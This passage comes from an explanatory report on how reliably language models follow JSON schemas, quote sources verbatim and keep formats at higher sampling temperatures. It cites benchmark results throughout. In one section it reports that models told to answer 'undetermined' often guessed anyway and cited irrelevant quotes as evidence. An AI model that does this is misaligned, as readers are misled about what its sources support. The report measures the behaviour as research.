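Length limits explain most of the difference. Verma's schema allowed 250 characters for a note on coverage and 400 for an answer or a fact. Of Sonnet 4.6's 28 failed outputs, 18 exceeded one of these limits, often narrowly. The overlong notes had 251 to 315 characters. Models produce tokens of varying length, so they can only estimate a character count as they write. When Verma checked the same 178 outputs against a schema with limits of 800 to 1,200 characters, all 18 passed and the failure rate fell to 5.6%.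 Seven of the remaining ten failures were invalid identifiers. By contrast, the benchmark's schema for the two film directors specifies only types and required fields.

Code fences probably affect Sonnet 5's measured reliability. About 13% of its attempts in Verma's study contained a fence, yet it passed 98.4% of the time on Interfaze's leaderboard. If it had used fences equally often there and the benchmark had rejected them, its pass rate would have been at most about 87%. Either the benchmark removed the fences before parsing or its prompt led to fewer of them. Removing fences from Verma's outputs would lower Sonnet 5's failure rate from 21.4% to 9.6% and Haiku's from 66.1% to 44.2%.

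Verma's check also ignored extra fields and converted some values of the wrong type, both of which a strict validator may reject. Unlike the other study's rates, Verma's include retries, which happen only after a failure. But counting retries made little difference for Sonnet 4.6, which failed on 26 of its 150 first attempts (17.3%).

The benchmark's 97.5% is a reasonable expectation for a recent model on an ordinary schema with a few nested fields. It is too optimistic for a schema with tight length limits or strict patterns. Verma's own limits show how easy it is to write such a schema without noticing.

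### Smaller open models

Many organisations run smaller open models on their own computers to keep data private. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 of these models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on 995 emails such as sick notes and equipment requests. It compared several ways of requesting JSON. One put the schema and an example in the prompt. Another used the same kind of prompt but also had the software running the model enforce the schema.

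| Result over all models | Prompt only | Prompt and enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Failed outputs | 1,597 | 18 |
| Completely correct outputs | 7,791 | 7,646 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |

With the prompt alone, roughly 7% of outputs failed, even though the scoring program extracted JSON from any surrounding text before counting an output as a failure. Many of the failures came from Microsoft's Phi-3 models, so the rate for most other families was lower.

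Enforcement almost eliminated the failures but didn't increase the number of completely correct outputs. Some of the additional wrong values must come from outputs that had previously been unreadable. But the number of completely correct outputs from DeepSeek-R1 14B fell from 433 to 364, so this doesn't explain all of the additional wrong values.

Size mattered most among the smallest models. With the prompt alone, 37% of the imperfect outputs from the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 had a missing field, compared with 1.2% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Larger versions almost never left out a field. Nearly all their errors were wrong values, as were most of the remaining errors in the largest models.

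### Some rules are much harder than others

The same model can follow one format perfectly and often break another. In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-32B to predict how people would label pieces of text. When it predicted each person's label, all its outputs complied on all four datasets. When it predicted the share of people who would choose each label, the shares had to add up to 1, and compliance varied by dataset.

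| What people had judged | Form of the prediction | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a reply is ironic | 2 shares | 100% |
| How sarcastic a reply is | 6 shares | 99.3% |
| How two statements are logically related | Nested, with shares for each of 3 relations | 93.9% |
| How closely two questions match | 11 shares | 86.2% |

In the last case the JSON was valid, but the eleven numbers often didn't add up to exactly 1. The model writes the numbers one after another, so it has to choose the last ones to complete the total, without a calculator. A program can easily fix this by dividing each number by the total. An overlong answer is harder to fix, because cutting off the end may change the meaning.

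Arithmetic rules aren't always hard for models to follow. Verma's schema required the model to state how many entities or facts it had listed, and every output that reached this check gave the right number. This was an easy test, though, because the lists had at most eight items and outputs with other errors never reached the check.

Special characters caused more failures in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which collected about 40,000 schemas from public sources, many of them long and deeply nested. GPT-4o produced valid output for 84.5% of the complex schemas. This fell to 61.6% when a field's description added a rule in ordinary words, such as that the value must be a strong password, and to 37.1% when the model had to copy a string of special characters into a field.

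Such a string needs escaping: JSON requires a backslash before each backslash as well as before each quotation mark. Suppose Milo's record said that he was "off his food", with the quotation marks. A model that quotes this line has to write:

```
{"evidence": "Owner says Milo is \"off his food\"."}
```

If the model leaves out the first backslash, the JSON reader takes the quotation mark before "off" as the end of the text and can't read any of the object. An instruction to copy exactly can therefore make a format failure more likely. The test strings were awkward mixtures of backslashes and punctuation, so GPT-4o would probably score higher than 37.1% on ordinary quotations. Lu and colleagues raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on this task from 12.0% to 69.9% by training it with rewards from a program that checked its output against the schema.

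### Answers from a permitted list

Recent models rarely choose a value outside a short list. Verma's schema had three such lists: five entity types, seven question types, and three confidence levels (low, medium and high). A forbidden value was the main error in only eight of 3,997 attempts. All eight were among the 973 first attempts at the first step (less than 1%), and retries fixed every one.

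The list of question types in that step had entries such as "who", "where" and "comparison" but none for "which". When a question fits no entry, the most natural answer breaks the rule, as it did with the street address. The "NA" answers in the cat study may have a similar cause. If a record doesn't mention vomiting, "NA" describes it better than "false", but the prompt permitted only "true" and "false".

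Failures of this kind differ in how safely a program can repair them. In Milo's case, a model might produce any of these:

| Output | Problem | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| true, because he vomited on Tuesday | Added explanation | Keep the first word |
| yes | Synonym | Convert to "true" |
| NA | No decision | None without rereading the record |
| I can't give veterinary advice. | Refusal | None without asking again |

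Converting "NA" to "false" would wrongly turn a missing answer into a finding that the cat did not vomit. It is safer to keep such cases separate and report how many there were.

Added explanations and refusals were also rare in Verma's study. Only nine failures had an introduction before the JSON, all from Claude Sonnet 4.6. No attempt was a plain refusal, but the questions were about Wikipedia articles and company accounts, which give a model little reason to refuse. Medical or political questions might lead to more refusals. Very small models are much less dependable. Llama 3.2 1B, as described earlier, often listed all the permitted answers instead of choosing one.

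Some evaluations avoid forbidden answers by comparing the model's first-token probabilities for the permitted answers and recording the most probable one, without having the model write a reply. The recorded answer is always permitted, but it may not be the one the model would have written. Suppose the permitted answers to a question about Milo are "true" and "false", and the first token has these invented probabilities: 70% for "Based", 12% for "false" and 8% for "true". The evaluation records "false". If the model wrote a reply, it would most likely begin with "Based" and might continue "on the record, Milo vomited on Tuesday, so the answer is true."

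The two methods disagree because the figures of 12% and 8% describe only replies that start with the answer, and this model seldom starts that way. Haiku, which ran at temperature 0, is an extreme case. It began all 475 first attempts with a code fence, so its most probable first token had nothing to do with the answer. A first-token score is more trustworthy if the researchers also let the model write some full replies and report how often the first token and the full reply give the same answer.

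## How reliably do models quote a source word for word?

A format rule is the same for every record, but the right wording of a quote depends on the source. After `{"vomiting":`, the valid answer is always either true or false. Inside a quote, only one next word is right, and a different word may be more common in ordinary English. After copying "Owner reports Milo", for example, a model should write the record's misspelt "vomitted", although "vomited" is far more common in its training text. It may also write "twice" where the record has "2x", or skip a minor word because the sentence often reads more smoothly without it.

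### How a model copies

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a type of head that copies text, called an induction head. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the logit of the token that followed that occurrence. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that labels each token with the token before it.

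In Milo's case, if each word is one token, the earlier head labels "vomitted" in the record as coming after "Milo". The induction head matches this label to the "Milo" the model has just written and raises the logit of "vomitted". Once the model has written "vomitted", the same steps lead to "2x". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, explains that these two kinds of head are enough for copying in a two-layer model. Larger models use a more complex mechanism based on the same principle.

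Matching nearby text works badly when a source repeats itself, because the same few words can have several continuations. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings of zeros and ones, and to turn lists of measurements into Python lists. All three failed on a substantial share of inputs, and their accuracy on longer ones often fell well below 50%. In a further test, the researchers repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then flipped some symbols at random. The models copied more accurately when the flips broke up more of the repetition. This suggests that they find their place by matching nearby text rather than by tracking their position.

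*Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) describes another study, in which leading models copied random strings almost perfectly but wrote a repeated character the wrong number of times. Given 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 wrote 79,984 in one case and 224 in another.

Ordinary prose is much less repetitive than these strings. Clinic records may be harder to quote accurately, since a vet can paste the same normal findings into the notes for every visit. A model could then start copying the notes from one visit and continue with those from another.

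Standard transformers have to learn to copy during training, and they learn it imperfectly. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) added a dedicated copying component to models with 1.7 billion parameters. These models copied random sequences better than ordinary models did, and developed only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models.

Models can also copy by meaning. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second type of induction head, which copies whole words or names at once and also helps with translation. When they disabled the heads that copy single tokens, three of the four models they tested could still copy lists of English words but not lists of nonsense. Asked to copy a literary sentence with 32 of these single-token heads disabled, Llama 2 7B changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and dropped "not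 without pleasure". Llama 3 8B, treated the same way, rewrote a Python loop as a shorter equivalent.

The experiment shows how a model can keep the meaning of a sentence while losing its wording, as in the tidied-up quote about Milo. It doesn't prove that ordinary misquotations arise this way, because an intact model uses both routes together.

### Narrow margins and long passages

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, measured how strongly other tokens compete with the one in the source. They define the source margin as

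margin = logit of the source's next token − highest logit of any other token

Greedy decoding copies the source's token whenever the margin is positive. In Qwen3-8B, most correctly copied tokens had a large positive margin, while the margins for errors clustered around zero. In one example, the model wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv" while copying a random key. The margin was just below zero at that point, and the text on either side was correct.

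Narrow margins also affect where a quote ends. Qwen3-8B was asked to quote a full laboratory procedure but stopped after one sentence, because the first word of the next sentence had a negative margin. A model copies past the end of the requested passage when the next source token still has a small positive margin. The tests used temperature 0, so random sampling didn't cause these errors.

Their benchmark asks for long passages and counts an output as correct only if it matches the target exactly:

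| Model | Contract clauses | Scientific articles | Program code | Random keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.7% | 68.3% | 54.1% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 77.2% | 80.3% | 67.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 19.1% | 41.4% | 96.1% | 42.8% |

Larger models also struggled with the contracts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of three commercial models, reproduced 56.0% of the clauses exactly.

The contract scores probably understate how well models copy, because a model also failed if it selected the wrong clause, left out the heading or numbering, or didn't place the clause correctly inside JSON. Further training on examples of the task raised Qwen3-8B's score from 16.3% to 96.5%, which suggests that it could already copy but had to learn the task's exact requirements. The random keys test copying more directly, and Qwen3-8B still got a third of them wrong.

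Longer quotes are more likely to contain an error. If a model has an independent 99.9% chance of copying each token correctly, it will copy a 30-token quote exactly 97% of the time and a 300-token passage only 74% of the time. In practice, errors concentrate at a few difficult tokens, so these figures are only a rough guide.

### Fourteen models on clinical guidelines

Recent models copy short passages far more reliably. *Verifiable by Construction* tested 14 models on 222 questions about cardiovascular disease and diabetes. GPT-4o mini wrote the questions from 74 subsections of four American clinical guidelines. Another model selected relevant sections for each question, and all 14 models received the same selection. The prompt asked for two or three short sentences. After each clinical claim, the model had to name a section and give a "SHORT verbatim passage" from it. The average quote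 length ranged from 108 to 208 characters across models.

The study checked whether each claim had a quote, whether the quote was verbatim, and whether it supported the claim. A quote counted as verbatim if it matched the source exactly or after normalisation. A quote with an ellipsis also counted if its fragments appeared in the source in the same order.

| Model | Quotes | Exact | Normalised | With ellipsis | Total accepted |
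|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,065 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 682 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 702 | 98.9% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 717 | 93.0% | 6.0% | 0.1% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 673 | 96.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 99.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 845 | 97.4% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 715 | 96.9% | 1.8% | 0.1% | 98.9% |
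| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 724 | 94.6% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 807 | 90.0% | 7.6% | 0.1% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 960 | 94.3% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 676 | 88.5% | 4.0% | 2.1% | 94.5% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 713 | 61.7% | 15.4% | 1.7% | 78.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 783 | 44.8% | 23.9% | 0.3% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 450 | 55.8% | 3.1% | 7.3% | 66.2% |

Eleven of the 14 models had more than 94% of their quotes accepted. The other three are small models, and their ranking depends on the matching rule. Haiku ranks above GPT-4.1 mini on total accepted quotes but has a lower share of exact ones. A plain text search would miss more than half of Haiku's quotes.

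These three models also left many claims without a quote. GPT-4.1 mini attached one to 49.6% of its claims, GLM-4.7 Flash to 66.1% and Haiku to 74.8%, while the others reached at least 92%. GPT-4.1 mini's share was low partly because it tended to put its quotes at the end of the answer, and the study credited a quote only to the claim just before it. When a quote could count for up to five preceding claims, GPT-4.1 mini's share rose to 86.3%.

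The test conditions were favourable, because every question had an answer in the guidelines and the models didn't have to search for the relevant sections. Results elsewhere vary more. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, gave four models the public records of 16 fictional companies and asked for answers with exact quotations. The share of cited answers with at least one non-verbatim quote was 1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 8% for Gemma 4 26B, 21% for Mistral Medium 3.5 and 30% for Llama 3.1 8B. When Al Ameen added 64 articles to the records, Llama's share rose to 48%, while the other models' shares fell slightly. This measure is stricter than a rate per quote, because an answer counts as a failure if even one of its quotes is inexact.

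In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) observed that two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, often missed an exact quote by only a few tokens. The models were also better at finding the right document than the right passage. On biomedical questions, Qwen3-8B scored 58 out of 100 for its choice of documents but only 6 for how closely its quotes matched the passages annotators marked.

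Older models could be unreliable even by a lenient standard. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on five datasets and counted a failure only if a response contained no valid quote. GPT-4 never failed on Wikipedia comments but failed on 40.3% of questions about medical treatments, where the sources were scientific articles. Gemini failed on 25.0% of the same questions. Elbakian and Carton suspected that the length of the articles caused the failures, but they used a different version of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, for the long documents, so GPT-4's results don't isolate the effect of length.

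### The wording of the request

A low verbatim rate may mean that the prompt didn't ask for exact copying. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, Chen and Ou (2026) had models draft education plans for children with special needs. The models had to extract parents' concerns from ten synthetic interviews and give a quote for each. The prompt asked for concerns drawn from the parent's own words but didn't say the quotes had to be exact.

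GPT-5.4 copied 15 of its 32 quotes verbatim (46.9%), and Gemini 3 Flash Preview copied 13 of 32 (40.6%). Ignoring punctuation raises both rates to 59.4%. With the same prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 copied 38 of 40 verbatim (95.0%), and Llama 4 Maverick copied 34 of 36 (94.4%). Teachers had corrected a model's drafts to produce the reference answers, and all 17 quotes in those answers were verbatim.

GPT-5.4 reached 97.4% on the clinical guidelines, where the prompt explicitly required verbatim quotes. This probably explains much of the gap, but the language and the task also differed, and 32 quotes from ten interviews are a small sample.

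Zhang and colleagues reworded the prompts for Qwen3-8B and changed nothing else. With one paraphrase, the model copied 77.9% of the passages from scientific articles and 71.2% of the code exactly. With the other, it copied 55.9% of the article passages and 89.5% of the code. The wording that worked better for articles worked worse for code, so prompts are worth testing on the documents they will be used for.

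### Altered, shortened, stitched and invented quotes

Misquotations differ in how much harm they do and how easy they are to detect. Suppose another invented record covers two visits:

> Visit on 3 May: vomiting daily. Visit on 10 May: no vomiting, eating well.

| Error | Quote | Exact match | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | Visit on 3 May: vomited every day. | Fail | Same meaning, but a text search can't find it |
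| Shortened | vomiting, eating well | Pass | Reverses the finding of the second visit |
| Stitched | Visit on 3 May: ... no vomiting | Fail | Assigns the second visit's finding to the first |
| Invented | Owner declined blood tests. | Fail | Provides evidence of something that nobody recorded |

If a model corrects a spelling when it quotes a source, the change rarely matters to a reader. But a single wrong letter makes a security key useless, and a changed dose could injure a patient.

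Shortened quotes are the hardest to catch automatically. If the model cuts words only from the beginning or end, the rest still matches the source exactly and passes even the strictest string check. A reader has to see the words around the quote to notice a missing "no". Software can help by showing the whole sentence with the quoted part highlighted.

A quote stitched together from fragments of a source can be false even though every word is in the source. The example in the table fails an exact match but would pass the ellipsis rule in *Verifiable by Construction*, because both fragments appear in the record in order and each has at least ten characters. GPT-4o made a similar error with "occasional diarrhea."

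Invented quotes can do the most harm if a reader believes them, since they may support a claim that has no basis. A string check catches them but can't distinguish them from slightly altered quotes, which were much more common in *TenetBench*.

### Genuine quotes that prove too little

The stronger models in *Verifiable by Construction* copied quotes accurately, but many of the quotes didn't fully support the claims. Claude Opus 5 made 658 claims and attached a verbatim quote to 645 of them (98.0%), but the judge model rated only 244 (37.1%) as fully supported by their quotes. In nearly all the other cases, the quote supported part of the claim.

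The table gives percentages of all the claims each model made. Its last column adds claims for which a later search found the missing evidence.

| Model | With a quote | With a verbatim quote | Fully supported | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
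| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

One of Opus 5's answers concerned a pregnant patient at risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition that involves high blood pressure. It advised counselling her about low-dose aspirin and quoted a guideline. Comparing the claim with the quote piece by piece shows the gap:

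| Part of the claim | Matching words in the quote |
|---|---|
| She should receive counselling about low-dose aspirin | "should be counseled about the benefits of low-dose (81 mg/day) aspirin" |
| The dose is 81 mg daily | "81 mg/day" |
| Aspirin reduces her risk of preeclampsia | "to reduce the risk of preeclampsia" |
| She should start from 12 weeks' gestation | None |

The starting date may be correct, but a clinician can't confirm it from the quote. The quote also begins after the subject of its sentence, so it doesn't show which patients the guideline refers to. Because the rest of the claim matches the quote closely, a hurried reader could easily assume the quote covers the date too.

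Additions like this date accounted for 347 of the 401 Opus 5 claims whose quote was verbatim but did not fully support the claim. Most of the others overstated the strength of a recommendation. Length was part of the cause, because longer claims contain more details to support. Just over half of Opus 5's quoted claims had at least 35 words, and the judge found full support for 28.1% of these, compared with 59.3% of those under 25 words. But GPT-5.4 reached 72.1% on claims of at least 35 words, so Opus 5 must also have chosen its quotes less well.

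The request for a short quote may have contributed. When the researchers repeated the test with a prompt that asked for a passage that "supports EVERY point the claim makes", Opus 5's share of fully supported claims rose from 37.1% to 54.0%. The true gain is probably smaller, because Opus 5 had scored 43.4% and 43.2% in two more runs with the original prompt. Quotes became about 27% longer on average, and some models copied them less reliably. GPT-5 mini's share of claims with a verbatim quote fell from 99.1% to 94.7%, although its share of fully supported claims rose from 78.3% to 88.6%.

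Most of the missing evidence was in the sections the models had received. The researchers had DeepSeek-V4-Flash search those sections for passages that covered the unsupported details in 345 of Opus 5's partly supported claims. It found passages for 316 of them, which raised the share of supported claims to 85.1%. Opus 5 had therefore rarely made up the details, but had failed to quote the evidence for them. The 85.1% is less certain than the other figures because the researchers checked that the recovered passages were verbatim but relied on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's judgement that they supported the claims.

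The original support ratings are better validated. Two of the researchers independently rated 70 pairs of claims and quotes. One agreed with the judge on 91% of them and the other on 89%. The exact rate of full support still depends on which model is the judge. Among Opus 5's claims with a verbatim quote, DeepSeek-V4-Flash found full support for 37.8%, GPT-5 mini for 38.9% and Grok 4.3 for 29.6%.

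When the source contains no evidence, a model may attach an irrelevant quote to a guess. Many of Al Ameen's questions concerned facts that companies don't publish, such as whether they are preparing a funding round. The models were instructed to answer "undetermined" if the evidence was insufficient, but they often answered anyway. One model answered that a company was not preparing a funding round and cited a sentence about the previous year's accounts.

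In a blind audit of the correct answers whose quotes were all verbatim, the quotes established the answer in 65% of cases for Gemini, 30% for Gemma, 27% for Mistral and 3% for Llama. After Al Ameen added the 64 articles, which stated many of the answers in plain prose, these shares rose to 90%, 74%, 74% and 48%.

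## Why does a higher temperature break formats and quotes?

Many of the failures described so far happened at temperature 0. At higher temperatures, the software sometimes picks a token other than the most probable one. How often this breaks an instruction depends on the temperature, how the model spreads probability over the wrong tokens, and how many tokens have to be right.

### From temperature to odds

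Under the temperature formula, one token is exp((z_i − z_j) / T) times as probable as another. At T = 1 this ratio is exp(z_i − z_j), so at any other temperature

odds at T = (odds at T = 1)^(1/T)

A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, and a temperature of 2 takes their square root.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, apply the same rule to a model that copies strings of zeros and ones, where each step has one right symbol and one wrong one. A real vocabulary has many wrong tokens. Suppose N of them are equally probable, and the right token is r times as probable as each of them at T = 1. The probability of drawing the right token is then

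p = 1 / (1 + N × r^(−1/T))

The table applies this formula to three invented situations. With a close competitor, the right token has a 90% probability at T = 1 and a single wrong token has 10%. With a long tail, the right token has 99.9%, and 1,000 wrong tokens share the remaining 0.1% equally. When the wrong token leads, it has 60% and the right one has 40%.

| Chance of the right token | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
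|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One close competitor | 100% | 98.8% | 90.0% | 81.2% | 75.0% |
| Long tail | 100% | over 99.99% | 99.9% | 90.9% | 50.0% |
| Wrong token leads | 0% | 30.8% | 40.0% | 43.3% | 44.9% |

### One close competitor

A close competitor is a plausible alternative to the right token. For example, a model quoting a record that says "Owner reports Milo vomitted" might, after copying the first three words, assign a 90% probability to the misspelling and 10% to the correct spelling, "vomited". Greedy decoding always copies the misspelling, as a verbatim quote requires. Sampling at T = 0.5 breaks the quote by correcting the spelling about once in 80 attempts, and sampling at T = 1 does so about once in 10.

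The choice between sampling and greedy decoding matters more when a competing token is almost as likely as the top one. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, give the example of a correct fact whose first token has a probability of 0.51. Greedy decoding always selects that token, while sampling at T = 1 misses it almost half the time. They suggest this is one reason Pythia 12B, an older open model, listed fewer correct facts as they raised the temperature.

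### A long tail

Suppose a model has just written `true` in Milo's JSON and should now write a comma. At T = 1, the comma has a probability of 99.9%, and each of the 1,000 tail tokens has a probability of one in a million. At T = 2, the odds favoring the comma over any one tail token shrink from about 1,000,000:1 to about 1,000:1, so the 1,000 tail tokens together are about as likely as the comma.

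The effect of a higher temperature depends heavily on how many tokens share the 0.1%. If a single competitor held all of it, that competitor's chance would rise to only 3% at T = 2. If 128,000 tokens shared it equally, the comma's chance would fall to 66% at T = 1.5 and 8% at T = 2. The comma has a 99.9% chance at T = 1 in every case, so a model's error rate at T = 1 is a poor guide to its error rate at higher temperatures.

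Lowering the temperature to T = 0.7 reduces the chance of drawing any of the 1,000 tail tokens from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 370,000. This fits the rule of thumb in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, which recommends 0.3 to 0.7 for classification and structured outputs. But at T = 0.7 the model still draws the close competitor about once in 24 draws.

Real models do have long tails. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, examined one step in a science-fiction story by Llama 3.1 8B. The four most probable tokens covered 90% of the probability at T = 1, but it took 51,845 tokens to cover 90% at T = 2. The next word was uncertain at that step, with the most probable token at 45%, so the tail would probably be smaller at most points in a quote.

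Tokens sampled from the tail can break exact formats. Roush and colleagues had three Qwen3.5 models fix software bugs by writing commands, where a stray character or a broken quotation mark can make a command unreadable. With plain sampling, the models fixed between 34% and 72% of the bugs at T = 1 and none at T = 1.5. According to the researchers, such failures happen because the command format breaks before the quality of the models' reasoning can matter.

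A further experiment separates the effect of improbable tokens from that of close competitors. Serving software usually applies the temperature first and then discards improbable tokens, so a higher temperature changes which tokens survive. Roush and colleagues reversed the order, choosing the permitted tokens at T = 1 and applying the higher temperature only to those. They tested this on long structured outputs, such as tables extracted from web pages. At T = 1.5, the score for one common sampling method rose from 1% to 25%. Temperature still evened out the probabilities of the leading tokens, so most of the damage must have come from the extra tokens that survive when the higher temperature is applied first.

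The size of the tail varies between models. Gemma 4 31B fixed about half of the bugs at T = 1.5 with every sampling method the researchers compared. In long pieces of writing at that temperature, its most probable token usually covered 90% of the probability, while in three other models it typically took at least 28,000 tokens to cover the same share. Roush and colleagues suspect that a cap on Gemma's logits keeps its probabilities concentrated, but they did not test this.

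### How small risks add up

The probability of copying a passage exactly is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated assuming the earlier tokens were correct. Longer quotes are therefore more likely to contain an error, and a higher temperature makes this effect much stronger.

The next table assumes that every token has the long tail from the previous example.

| Tokens that must all be right | T = 1 | T = 1.2 | T = 1.5 |
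|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.9% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 38.5% |
| 30 | 97.0% | 74.2% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 36.9% | 0.007% |

At T = 0.5, even the 100-token passage would fail only about once in 10 million attempts. It would fail about once in 10 attempts at T = 1 and almost every time at T = 1.5. A temperature that seems safe for a single word can therefore be far too high for a paragraph.

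For small risks, the chance of any error in N tokens is at most N times the largest error rate of a single token, a limit that Veličković and colleagues apply to copying. With 100 tokens and an error rate of 0.1%, the limit is 10%, close to the exact figure of 9.5%.

A competing token that is rare at T = 1 can become a frequent problem at a higher temperature. If its probability is one in a million at T = 1, it rises to about one in 1,000 at T = 2, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens with such a competitor at each step would choose one about 10 times. Roush and colleagues showed this effect by taking a strict sampling method that often permits only one token and forcing it to keep at least two at every step. At T = 2, the average number of format errors per bug-fixing attempt rose from 0.06 to 9.6.

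### Where the arithmetic is too simple

The table assumes that every token has the same risk of error, although copying errors mostly occur at a few difficult tokens. The product doesn't require errors to be independent, because a single error makes the passage inexact. It is harder to predict how many errors a passage will contain, because one error can make the next more or less likely.

The model sometimes recovers from an error, as Qwen3-8B did after writing "Ipv" instead of "IPv". In other cases, everything after the error also goes wrong, because the model predicts each new token from text that now includes the mistake.

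In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) found many such collapses among 13 open models. Between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, six of the models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which the models reason before they answer. Far more outputs ran to the length limit or never gave an answer, while the share of wrong answers didn't rise. La Rosa had another model label a sample of these outputs without being shown the temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, it labelled every sampled output that hit the limit as degenerate at T = 1.3 and as coherent but cut off at T = 0.7.

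On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, only two of the 13 models lost more than 12 points. Answers there were about half as long (a median of 212 tokens, compared with 398), so the models had fewer chances to go wrong. The tests also differ in subject and difficulty, so length may not be the whole explanation.

The table also treats every token except one as wrong, but in ordinary writing many tokens would be acceptable. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) found that models at T = 1.5 did poorly on maths and programming but still did relatively well on open-ended requests. A reply to an open-ended request can change direction after an unusual word and still be good, but a program may no longer run after an unusual token.

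### Why quotes should suffer before JSON

This arithmetic suggests that exact quotes should break first as temperature rises, then JSON, then one-word answers. That order is an inference, and it depends on how many tokens must be correct and how many alternatives are acceptable for each one.

A one-word answer may involve only one risky draw, and some errors don't break the format. If the model draws "false" instead of "true", the answer is wrong but still permitted. In the toy example about Milo, at T = 2, the chance of "true" was 62.9%, but the chance of a permitted answer was 86.0%.

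JSON has more places where an error makes the output unreadable. In Milo's record, the brackets, field names and punctuation might take 10 tokens, nearly all of which have to be right. The text inside the evidence field is much less likely to break the JSON, because a strange word leaves it valid and only a few characters, such as an unescaped quotation mark or a line break, would make it unreadable. JSON should therefore hold up well until the tail is large enough to put the structural tokens at risk.

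An exact quote has no such safe stretches, because every token has to match the source. It also probably has more close competitors, such as the correct spelling of a word the source misspells. Suppose two tokens in a 30-token quote have the close competitor from the first table, and the other 28 have the long tail.

| Chance of no error from | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2 tokens with a close competitor | 97.6% | 81.0% | 66.0% |
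| The 28 tokens with a long tail | over 99.99% | 97.2% | 6.9% |
| All 30 tokens | 97.6% | 78.8% | 4.6% |

Up to T = 1, nearly all the errors come from the two close competitors. At T = 1.5, most come from the tail. If GPT-4o's probabilities resemble these, close competitors are the more likely reason its quotes in the cat study became less exact between temperatures 0 and 1. Such errors would mostly be small, plausible changes of wording, while errors from the tail would look more like gibberish.

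To test this explanation, a researcher could feed a model the correct quote as if the model had written it and record the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each position. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) uses a similar method to calculate the probability of a passage without generating any text. These probabilities would show how many close competitors each quote has and how large its tails are. The researcher could also use them to predict the share of exact quotes at any temperature, then compare that prediction with real outputs. Recording only the few most probable tokens wouldn't be enough, because it would miss most of the tail.

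A second measurement would show which tokens matter for which instruction. *Control the Temperature* (2025) defines the sampling risk at a given point in a text as

risk = R(x) − average of R(x, v)

Here x is the text so far, and R(x) is the score if greedy decoding completes it. The average is over the possible next tokens v, weighted by their probabilities, with greedy decoding completing the text after each one. The paper scores the accuracy of the final answer, but a researcher could instead score an output 1 if it passes a check and 0 if it fails.

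Suppose the model is about to copy the misspelling "vomitted" from a source at T = 1, and greedy decoding would complete both the quote and the JSON correctly. Sampling the next token has a 10% chance of changing the spelling, which would break the exact match. The risk of a parse failure at the same position is 0, because the JSON is readable with either spelling. If measurements on many records showed that structural tokens were just as risky as quoted ones, the explanation given here would be wrong or at least incomplete.

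### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee compliance

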